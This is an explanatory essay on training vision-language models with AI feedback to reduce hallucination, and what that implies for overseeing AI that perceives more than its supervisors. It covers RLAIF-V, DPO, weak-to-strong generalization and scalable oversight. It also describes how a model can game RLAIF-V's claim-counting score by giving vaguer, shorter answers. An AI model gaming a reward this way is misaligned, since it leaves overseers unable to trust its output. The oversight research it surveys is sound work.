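# What AI feedback on image descriptions implies for supervising AI that sees more than its overseers

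## What does it mean to supervise a system that sees more than its supervisor?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In part of its training, called supervision, a person or another AI model judges its answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more answers of the kind the judge preferred. This works as long as the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. An AI judge need not be better than the model it supervises. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used feedback from openly available models to reduce false statements about images, and in one case the feedback came from the model being trained.

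One of their examples of a statement to judge is "The clock reads around 11:20." Anyone who can tell the time can check it by looking at the photograph. "This retina belongs to a woman", said of a photograph of the back of an eye, is harder to check. Image classifiers predict a patient's sex from such photographs well above chance, yet retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task" (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). The 26 ophthalmologists tested in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) picked the male eye out of a male–female pair 51.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An ophthalmologist would need information from outside the photograph, such as the patient's file, to check whether the statement is true.

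### How a vision-language model works, and how it goes wrong

The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a projector connects a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into patch features, lists of numbers that each describe one small area. The projector converts these lists into "visual tokens" in the format the language model uses for text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model receives the visual tokens along with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time, basing each token on the picture, the question and the answer so far. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on text. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), they first train only the projector, then train the projector and the language model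 together.

The part of the model that writes the answer learned from a great deal of text before it received any images, and it can write a fluent description whether or not the image supports it. A hallucination is a statement in a model's answer that the image does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes two causes: habits from text override the visual evidence, or the visual part of the model misreads the image. As an example of the first, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever a clock's hands show, probably because clocks in advertisements so often show that time. Models still often misread clocks in 2026. In the tests in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came within five minutes of the right time on 41% of clean clock images, and the small open model Molmo2-8B on 63.6%.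 Statements that are hard for a model to get right can still be easy for a person to check, which helps a supervisor.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label hallucinations as inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text, miscounts or other. A hedge such as "it looks like" does not count as a hallucination, but a factual claim that nobody can verify from the image does. That rule is sensible for ordinary photographs. Applied to an image of a retina, though, it would make "This retina belongs to a woman" a hallucination even when the claim is true, because people can't verify it by looking. A supervisor who gave feedback by that rule would train the model to leave out whatever the supervisor cannot see.

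### How preference pairs train a model

Feedback commonly takes the form of preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt (here an image with a question or an instruction), together with a mark that says which is better. The older recipe for using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate "reward model" that predicts which answer people will prefer. It then trains the main model to produce answers that score well without straying far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward model. It adjusts the main model directly, so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

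$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad\text{where}\quad s(y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, image included. $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler (the person or model giving the feedback) marked as better, and $y_l$ is the other one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of all such triples, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it.
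- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
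- $s(y)$ is a score for answer $y$: above zero if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference, below zero if less likely.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the older recipe. They start with the model that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assume, following the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. The prompt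 term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the logarithm.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely as under the reference and the worse one half as likely. The difference inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14, $\sigma$ of that is about 0.53, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

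Nothing in this measures whether an answer is true. The image enters only as part of $x$, and the labeler alone decides which answer counts as $y_w$. If the labeler prefers a false description, training makes that description more likely. DPO's weighting of examples can make this worse, because a pair counts for more the more the model has come to favour the answer the labeler rated lower. When the labels are right, this concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but a wrong label pushes the model harder away from the true answer if the model has already moved towards it.

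### Two ways around a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels come from a supervisor much less able than the model. The work came from OpenAI, and a small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, and trained a far stronger model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave its ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization is the case where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels comes to outperform that supervisor. Their measure of it is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

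$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weakly trained strong model}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%. Then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. PGR is 0 when the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels does no better than the supervisor, and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

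Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its teacher in this way because the strong model has already acquired most of the ability in pretraining, the long first phase of learning from data, and the labels only have to draw it out. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 labeled for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised that to nearly 80%. On reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the usual recovery without such aids was only about 10%. This weakness is discouraging because picking the better of two answers is what a supervisor does.

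Burns and colleagues caution that their strong models' pretraining data included examples of human-level performance on the test tasks, which may have made the ability artificially easy to elicit. This concern is greater for vision than for text, because no such human record exists for much of what a model might see and people cannot. PGR also requires someone to have the correct answers, since without them there is no ceiling to compare with. Patients' files supply those answers when a model predicts a patient's sex from a retinal image, but PGR cannot be calculated for a feature that nobody has recorded by other means.

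Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites alongside it a 2016 definition that covered only how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively. The requirement has since become stricter. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses.

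The usual remedy is to give the overseer help from AI. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Even crude help can be useful. In Anthropic's first experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant scored substantially higher on two question-answering tests than the assistant did alone, and higher than they did without it.

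Weak-to-strong generalization keeps the poor labels and relies on how the student generalizes from them, while scalable oversight tries to improve the judgement behind the labels. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh calls them orthogonal approaches to the same problem and urges researchers to mix them freely. Some now combine them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model critiques the strong model's work instead of labelling it, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to help a weaker judge produce reward labels for a stronger model's answers. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

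Burns and colleagues point out that scalable oversight methods typically exploit some structure in the task. For example, the task may break into smaller parts, or an answer may be easier to check than to produce. Reading a clock has this kind of structure, because a judge can ask where the short hand points. To check a reading of a retinal image this way, the judge would first have to know what to ask about.

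### Acuity, access and inference

Superhuman perception means extracting true information from sensory data more reliably than the best human experts can. A model that reads ten thousand X-rays overnight, each as well as a good radiologist would, has no better perception than the radiologist. The information has to be true because a model that reports what nobody else can see may be superhuman or may be hallucinating, and an overseer who can only look at the picture can't tell which.

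An overseer can fail to check a claim for different reasons, and the field has no settled names for them. An *acuity gap* exists when the overseer and the model have the same data but the overseer cannot make out the feature. For example, an ophthalmologist can have a whole retinal photograph on screen and not notice whatever distinguishes a male eye from a female one.

In an *access gap*, the model has data that the overseer lacks. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) studied ten biologists who worked on tissue images with an AI agent. All ten relied heavily on the images to verify its results. All ten also rated a full explanation and the code as insufficient for trusting a result they could not see, giving them 1 or 2 out of 5. These are opinions, and the biologists might have judged better without the images than they expected. Still, if an agent gave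 biologists like these its conclusions without the images, they would face an access gap that, by their own account, explanation would not close.

An *inference gap* exists where the overseer sees the evidence but cannot follow what the model concludes from it. Chess is a clear example because the whole board is visible. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found signs that AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, encodes knowledge that human players lack. They extracted some of its concepts and taught them to four top grandmasters, who then did better on positions that illustrated those concepts. So teaching can narrow at least some inference gaps.

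An overseer may face several gaps at once. Suppose a model places a street scene in a particular country because of a utility pole half hidden behind a tree. An overseer might fail to make out the pole, or might see it but not know which countries use poles like that. If the overseer works from a written description, it may not mention the pole at all. The model's own explanation may not help much. *GeoRC* (2026) reported that machines and human experts were close in accuracy at locating photographs, but the best model it tested, GPT-4.1, still lagged behind the experts in setting out the evidence for its answer. It matters which gap an overseer faces, because a sharper copy of the photograph would not supply missing knowledge about poles, nor would that knowledge help an overseer who cannot find the pole.

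A person who has the photograph and can tell the time faces none of these gaps when checking the clock. Are image descriptions an unusually easy case for AI feedback, where a checker no better than the model can still help because it has the same image and can test each statement against it? And which lessons from that success still apply when the overseer cannot check the model's claims?

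## What have experiments with AI feedback on image descriptions shown?

The first AI labelers for image descriptions were much more capable than the students they supervised. In *Silkie* (2023), the labeler was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It scored 12 vision-language models' answers to more than 80,000 instructions, rating each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe a similar dataset with over 82,000 instructions and written reasons for the ratings. They trained a student on it with DPO.

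This is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model gains some of a stronger model's ability. Yu and colleagues considered it a temporary solution. They argued that as open models caught up with the best proprietary ones, developers would have to use labelers no better than the models they were training. A little earlier, *FGAIF* (2024) had used an open model, LLaVA 1.5, as the labeler. ChatGPT split each answer into parts of sentences, and LLaVA 1.5 marked each part for objects, attributes or relationships that the image did not support.

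### How RLAIF-V builds its preference pairs

Yu and colleagues published their method, RLAIF-V, as a preprint in 2024 and revised it in 2025. One round of it goes like this:

1. The student answers the same prompt several times. The image, the instruction and the settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes.
2. A text-only language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that can be true or false on their own. It leaves out opinions.
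3. The text model turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The labeler looks at the image and answers each question. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
5. Each answer receives a score, which is minus the number of rejected claims. Two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, and the method keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
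6. DPO trains the student on these pairs. The next round starts with the updated student and a new set of prompts.

In symbols, if $C(y)$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, the score is

$$S(y)=-\,\bigl|\{\,c\in C(y):\ p_{\text{no}}(c)>p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\bigr|$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{no}}(c)$ are the probabilities that the labeler gives to the two replies, and the bars count the claims in the set. Suppose one description makes 20 claims and the labeler rejects two of them, while another makes four claims and the labeler rejects one. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second becomes the preferred answer, although a larger share of it is wrong.

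The experiments ran for four rounds with 4,000 instructions each, so the student was trained on at most 32,000 pairs. For the smaller of the two students, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took six hours.

Every answer is sampled from the student under the same conditions because, if one answer in a pair came from a person or another model, the two would differ in style as well as in truth, and the student might learn the style. Yu and colleagues tested this on the prompts of an older dataset in which people had corrected models' descriptions by hand. The student did best when both answers in each pair were its own. It did worse when human-written answers replaced the preferred ones, even though the human-written answers were more accurate. Training on the original human corrections also gave a much worse result. Yu and colleagues attribute this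 to the models behind that dataset, whose typical hallucinations had little in common with the student's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an AI labeler judges better than a person, because the AI labeler had the advantage of judging the student's own mistakes.

### The main results

Yu and colleagues trained two models on AI feedback. LLaVA 1.5 7B, which has seven billion parameters, learned from the judgements of LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a later and larger model of the same family, while OmniLMM 12B learned from its own judgements.

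Object HalBench, the best-known test in these experiments, has models describe photographs in detail and checks the descriptions for common objects that are not in the photographs. The share of answers with at least one such object fell from 54.5% to 10.5% for the 7B student and from 19.4% to 4.5% for the 12B model that supervised itself.

These are large reductions, but the test counts only invented objects, and a model that rarely invents objects can still get colours, positions or actions wrong. Yu and colleagues also had people check 146 answers, a mix of long descriptions and replies to short questions, for hallucinations of any kind. The trained 12B model still hallucinated in 52 of them, or 35.6%, though the preprint had reported 29.5%. Both figures are lower than GPT-4V's 45.9% but far above the 4.5% on the narrower test.

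The preprint describes common object hallucination as "mostly eliminated" and therefore adds a broader test, with 360 instructions about 120 images. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's, using a description of the image, averaging about 700 words, that people have checked and extended. It judges which answer is more trustworthy, meaning freer of hallucinations, and which is better overall. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 such judgments.

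On the 261 instructions in the main part of this test, self-feedback training raised the 12B model's win rate against GPT-4V from 48.5% to 57.5% on trustworthiness and from 18.8% to 29.7% overall. The trained model remained well behind GPT-4V in giving useful answers.

### What "surpassing the labeler" means

The abstract of the preprint states that the 7B student outperformed its 34B labeler. On hallucination this is correct. The student's rate on Object HalBench was 10.5% and the labeler's 12.6%, and the student also did better in the human evaluation. On other measures the labeler stayed far ahead:

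| Measure | 7B student after training | 34B labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucinated object, Object HalBench (lower is better) | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4V on trustworthiness, preprint | 47.5% | 44.4% |
| Wins against GPT-4V overall, preprint | 20.7% | 35.4% |
| General visual ability, MMStar | 35.4 | 51.6 |

The two rows of wins come from a smaller set of 99 instructions. MMStar is a set of 1,500 difficult questions about images that covers six core abilities. The student's MMStar score rose a little during training, so its caution did not reduce its general ability. But it remained a much weaker model than its labeler, and it had learned to assert fewer false things, not to see more.

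Results by category suggest the same conclusion. On the main part of the preprint's test, the 7B student's win rate for trustworthiness rose from 36.0% to 49.0% after training on questions about the general content of an image. On questions that required reading text in the image, it stayed at 32.1%. There were only 28 such questions, so the test could have missed a small improvement. Still, these results are what one would expect if the feedback discouraged unsupported claims but did not improve the student's visual perception.

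A model can assert fewer false things by dropping its false claims and keeping the true ones, or by making fewer and vaguer claims altogether. The scoring rule in RLAIF-V allows the second, since an answer with no checkable claims gets the best possible score of zero. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a room before and after renovation. The trained 12B model mentioned neutral tones, "pops of color" from the artwork and a sense of elegance. Its answer contained little that could be wrong, but it didn't mention the renovation. GPT-4V described the walls, floor, ceiling and window frame, and listed the ornaments one by one.

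Yu and colleagues compared their rule, which counts rejected claims, with two others, each in a shorter run with the 7B student. With the count, 13.3% of the student's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object. The figure was 15.3% when the score was the labeler's average confidence in the claims, and 27.1% when it was the share of claims rejected. Scoring by share doesn't penalize an answer for being long, so its poor result could mean that much of the benefit of counting comes from favouring short answers. Alternatively, it may simply have produced worse labels, since its preferences matched human judgement in only 58.0% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for the count.

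A bias towards short answers did appear when Yu and colleagues used the trained model to choose among another model's answers. They measured quality with the score $s(y)$ from the DPO formula, which compares an answer's probability after training with its probability before. They had LLaVA 1.5 7B write 64 answers to a prompt and kept the one that the trained 12B model scored highest. The chosen answers contained fewer hallucinations but were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. After they corrected the score for length, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer than ordinary ones and still contained fewer hallucinations. So at least in choosing among finished answers, the learned preference for truthful answers does not depend on their being short.

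### How reliable were the labels?

Yu and colleagues showed people preference pairs and asked whether they agreed with the labeler. People agreed with the 34B labeler on 96.7% of pairs when it used claim splitting, but on only 66.7% when it gave each whole answer a single mark. They agreed with the 12B labeler on 90.0% of pairs when it used claim splitting. The labeling method seems to have mattered more than the labeler's size, presumably because a short question about one fact is easier to answer than a question about a whole paragraph.

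The agreement figures are inflated because an evaluator counted as agreeing if the preferred answer was at least as good as the other, so ties count as correct. If the two answers were equally good in 30% of the pairs, a labeler that chose at random would be counted as right in all of those and in half of the rest, or 65% overall. In that case, the 66.7% for marking whole answers may be little better than chance. An appendix reports a "pairwise accuracy" of 70.0% for the claim-counting rule. If this figure excludes ties, they may account for most of the gap between it and 96.7%.

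Yu and colleagues do not state how many pairs the evaluators judged. The three percentages correspond exactly to 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, so the sample may have been as small as 30, though 60 or 90 would fit too. With 30 pairs, the gap between splitting and not splitting would still be hard to attribute to chance. The gap between the 34B and the 12B labeler would be only two pairs, too few to show that the larger labeler was better.

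Training students on the labels is a more useful check of their quality, and it shows that a stronger labeler evidently doesn't guarantee a more truthful student. Yu and colleagues trained the same student on the same amount of data from VLFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4V, and it did worse than with their own open-model feedback. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistent result. LLaVA 1.5 7B scored 85.9 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and 83.7 after training on VLFeedback.

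### Who supervised whom?

The 34B labeler had almost five times as many parameters as its 7B student, hallucinated far less than the student did at the start, and did much better on MMStar. This was the usual arrangement of a stronger model supervising a weaker one, except that the labeler was an open model and not the best available. The 12B model's labeler was exactly as capable as the model itself. Neither run therefore tests weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

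The 12B run comes close in one respect. The labeler stayed fixed while the student changed, so from the second round on, the original OmniLMM was judging answers from a version of itself that already hallucinated less, and its feedback was still useful. But the student had not become able to see anything the labeler couldn't. It had the same vision encoder and original training, and it had become more careful in what it wrote.

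*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes RLAIF-V as peer feedback and objects that the method cannot reduce hallucinations on its own because it needs additional models. That objection is too strong for the 12B run, where the only outside help came from the text model that split the answers and wrote the questions. This model was a Llama 3 8B that Yu and colleagues had trained on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B. It never received the image, so it could not have supplied visual knowledge. It did supply some skill at breaking down paragraphs, which a weaker model might have lacked.

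Yu and colleagues also trained four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 13B, on the preference pairs from the first round of the 12B run. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in the 12B model that had written and judged the answers. Although LLaVA 1.5 13B is slightly larger than the 12B model, it was worse at avoiding hallucinations, so its improvement is not a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one. Before any of this training, OmniLMM 12B put a hallucinated object into 19.4% of its descriptions. The figure for LLaVA 1.5 13B was 44.8% in a later test by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. The tests differ (the 7B model scored 54.5% in one and 49.0% in the other), but the gap between the two models is too large for that to matter.

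Developers soon used the method to train released models. In *MiniCPM-V* (2024), OmniLMM 12B scored the answers of MiniCPM-V 2.0, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B scored those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Each scorer was larger than the model it helped train. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) still includes an RLAIF-V stage and extends it to video, where hallucination is especially common.

### Can a model supervise itself without any labeler?

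Several later methods build on the self-feedback result. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), a model checks its own answer, rewrites it to remove errors and add missing details, and is then trained to prefer the rewritten answer. With only 5,200 samples, this method had the lowest rate of hallucinated objects of those the paper compared.

Chen and colleagues studied self-checking, with some outside help, over several rounds. In their method, OSCAR, LLaVA 1.5 writes a description one sentence at a time and explores several continuations at each point. After each sentence, the model judges whether it mentions an object that is not in the image. OSCAR then forms preference pairs from the best and worst branches and trains the model on them with DPO.

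After three rounds the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6% for the 7B model and from 44.8% to 5.4% for the 13B model. The 13B result is as striking as anything in RLAIF-V. It is not the result of self-supervision alone, however. OSCAR also gives a reward for each complete description, and this reward is zero if the description names an object that is missing from a list made by human annotators. Chen and colleagues ran single rounds with parts of the method switched off, which allows a rough estimate of what each part contributed:

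| Feedback in one round, 7B model | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 49.0% |
| The model's verdict on each sentence | 45.6% |
| Reward for the whole description, with human object labels | 44.0% |
| Both | 32.0% |

Each kind of feedback in OSCAR helped little on its own, but combining them helped a lot. The result is some evidence that a model's own judgements become more valuable when accompanied by some reliable labels, but poor evidence that a model can correct itself without any access to the truth.

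OSCAR also shows that more cautious descriptions leave out more of the image. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the 7B model's descriptions covered 49.6% of the things in the image before training and 45.7% after. The 13B model's coverage fell from 50.9% to 47.6%. These losses are small compared with the fall in hallucination, so most of the improvement came from dropping false claims, though the models dropped some true ones too.

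Chen and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a better model's descriptions can make it hallucinate more, even where feedback makes it hallucinate less. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model with better vision, write detailed descriptions, and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B to imitate 10,000 of them. The share of LLaVA's answers on AMBER that contained a hallucination doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training on LLaVA's own unselected descriptions left the share almost unchanged, at 30.6%, and training on the descriptions OSCAR had selected reduced it to 15.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to small details in Qwen's descriptions that LLaVA can't make out. LLaVA can't learn to see these details from the text, so it learns to include similar ones by guessing. Longer descriptions also leave more room for mistakes, which would raise the share by itself, but length can't explain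 why LLaVA also got worse at POPE's yes/no questions the more of Qwen's descriptions it trained on.

This fits with Yu and colleagues' finding about human-written answers. Feedback on a student model's own answers can only move it among answers it could already give, whereas an example written by someone with better sight may require something the model cannot do. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) provides newer support from a different method. It adds a very small scoring layer to an unchanged vision-language model and trains that layer on altered captions and images, without human preferences. With a 32B model, the scorer matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks of judgement. But a scorer's rank on such benchmarks did not predict how well it picked the best of several answers in use. Performance in use improved only when the supervision came from checks that required few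 resources, made on answers from the same model the scorer would judge.

### Can peers teach each other to see more?

The experiment by Hernandez and colleagues is a partial exception to the conclusion that feedback makes models more careful but not more able. They formed a panel of three models with the same vision encoder and similar overall performance, but different language models (Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B). Each model wrote 15 answers to every question, and all three marked every answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including correctness. The method kept a pair of answers only if the panel's average mark for the better one was high and the marks for the two were far apart. All three models then trained on these pairs, and the process began again.

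After three rounds, the models' average score on 15 benchmarks had risen from about 48 to about 57. On MMStar, where the RLAIF-V student's score had barely changed, the three models' scores rose from 36.4, 33.1 and 38.6 to 46.2, 45.4 and 50.2. Hallucination improved much less, with POPE scores rising by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

The panel marked whole answers instead of splitting them into claims. Marking whole answers had worked badly for Yu and colleagues, but the strict selection of pairs may have made up for it, since ignoring close calls is one remedy for a labeler that is unreliable on them.

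The larger difference is where the answers came from. In RLAIF-V the student wrote every answer it trained on, while a model in the panel could train on a peer's answer that it might never have produced itself. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by adding a fourth model with almost no training in reading text in images, and it learned the skill from the other three. This was a real gain in ability, but it came from peers that already had the skill, so the stronger models were supervising the weaker one on this task.

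The experiment hints, but does not establish, that the panel learned something none of its members knew. Hernandez and colleagues also trained the Vicuna model on the correct answers to the 900,000 questions from which the panel's data came. It averaged 54.0, three points below the version that had learned from its peers without seeing a correct answer. They describe the official answers as short and noisy, so the gap may reflect the quality of those answers more than the wisdom of the panel. Some of the benchmarks also resembled the models' earlier training data, and progress appeared to level off after the third round. Scores rose when two larger models, of 34B and 40B, did the marking, so better judges still helped.

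### Has a weaker model supervised a stronger one?

Very few experiments on image descriptions have trained a model on feedback from a less capable one. The closest is in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025). Its preference data came mainly from Qwen2-VL-7B and also improved that model's more capable successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The older and weaker LLaVA 1.5 7B got worse when trained on the data. It improved only after all samples with answers longer than 150 words were removed, probably because the long answers described details that its low-resolution vision encoder could not pick up.

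In this case, preference data transferred more easily from the weaker model to the stronger one than the other way round. This is encouraging and agrees with what Chen and colleagues found when LLaVA imitated a model with better vision. But it is only one result, from a test of whether the data would suit other models. The two Qwen models are the same size and one generation apart, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that Burns and colleagues studied. The test also did not measure how much Qwen2.5-VL would have improved with labels from a supervisor as good as itself.

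The strict design, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, exists for text. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak language model first learns from a set of human preferences, for example 34,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, a fifth of a well-known dataset. It then labels the remaining comparisons, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Other work, such as *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), applies weak supervision to sorting images into categories. For descriptions, the equivalent experiment would use a labeler with demonstrably worse sight than the student to judge the student's claims. It would then compare the trained student with an identical one whose labels came from someone who could see everything in the picture.

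## Which features of the image case make checking easy?

In RLAIF-V, labelers that made plenty of mistakes themselves still gave feedback good enough to train on. Six features of the task could explain this:

1. The labeler has the same evidence as the student.
2. An answer splits into claims that the labeler can judge separately.
3. Confirming a stated detail is easier than finding it.
4. Many errors come from language habits and not from a failure to see, so the student already holds the right information.
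5. The student's errors are not aimed at the checker.
6. Independent ground truth exists, so developers can find out whether training worked.

Ordinary photographs meet some of these conditions much better than others.

### The same image, one claim at a time

The labeler receives the same image as the student, so there is no access gap. How much a judge knows about the image matters even when the judge is a strong model. In Yu and colleagues' own test, which gave GPT-4 a long description of the image, people agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts. They agreed with only 85 of 100 on an older test, which gave it just a human answer and a list of objects. The two tests also score answers differently, which may account for part of the difference.

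Descriptions of photographs are also easy to split into claims that can be checked separately. Whether the clock reads 11:20 doesn't depend on whether the woman below it is wearing a red coat. In RLAIF-V, splitting answers into claims raised people's agreement with the labeler from 66.7% to 96.7%. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) measured each step of a similar procedure. GPT-4o wrote questions to test models' explanations of their answers about photographs, then answered the questions itself. Three expert annotators reviewed 210 of the questions and found that 95.2% fitted the explanation and the image. Where the image contained enough information to answer the question, 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers were correct. GPT-4o is a far better checker than the labelers in RLAIF-V, so these figures show how well the procedure can work with a strong checker.

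*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence from text on whether splitting an answer helps, because splitting adds noise and sometimes makes the later check harder. A labeler can't check "It is red" unless whoever split the answer replaced "it" with "the car".

### Is confirming a detail easier than finding it?

Recognizing a name is usually easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links this to the gap between producing and verifying answers in language models, but it also cites text experiments that found no gap or the reverse.

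Chen and colleagues directly tested whether a model can catch objects it has invented when describing photographs. They had LLaVA 1.5 7B describe 500 images, picked out the invented objects, and asked the same model about each one, for example, "Is there a clock in the image?" Whenever it answered no, they deleted the object from the description. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. These figures imply that the model rejected only about two in five of its inventions when asked and confirmed the rest. The test also included no questions about real objects, so a model that always answered no would have had a perfect score.

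Vision-language models tend to favour "yes". *VaPR* (2025) shows that several do so even when "no" is correct, and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes the same bias across a wide variety of yes/no tasks. RLAIF-V is partly protected from this bias because it compares two answers to the same prompt. A labeler that says "yes" too readily rejects fewer claims in both answers, which produces more ties but doesn't necessarily reverse their ranking.

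In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten models that reason in writing before they answer. They inserted one false sentence at the start of the reasoning, for example that a cap is red when the photograph shows a black one. Every model had already answered the same questions correctly without the sentence. After it was inserted, the models got back to the right answer on an average of only 49.8% of the everyday photographs, with individual models ranging from 16% to 84%. A sentence with no factual content in the same place left 94% of answers correct, so the interruption alone does not explain the drop. When they replaced the photograph with a written description of the scene, recovery rose to 86%.

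A labeler in RLAIF-V has an easier job than a model with a falsehood in its own reasoning, because the labeler faces an open question. Still, a labeler that writes out its thoughts could restate a claim as a fact before checking it. Telling the models to check did not solve the problem, because they also began to reject true statements. Training them on examples of recovery worked better. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) found that vision-language models are not reliable at checking their own answers to reasoning problems. I would limit my reading to plain objects and attributes, where a direct question gets moderately more accurate answers from a model than a request for a description does.

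### Does the student already hold the right information?

If a model has registered that a traffic light is red and writes "green" anyway, feedback only has to change what it writes. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens, using a probe, a small classifier that reads information off a model's internal activity. For a question about the colour of a traffic light, the probe checks how the language model ranks colour words at each layer for each visual token covering the light. If "red" ranks consistently above the other colours, and the light itself is also detectable, the probe counts the evidence as present.

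By this measure, the right evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Probes make mistakes, so the paper also derives cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. As a further check, Veikherman's team increased the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

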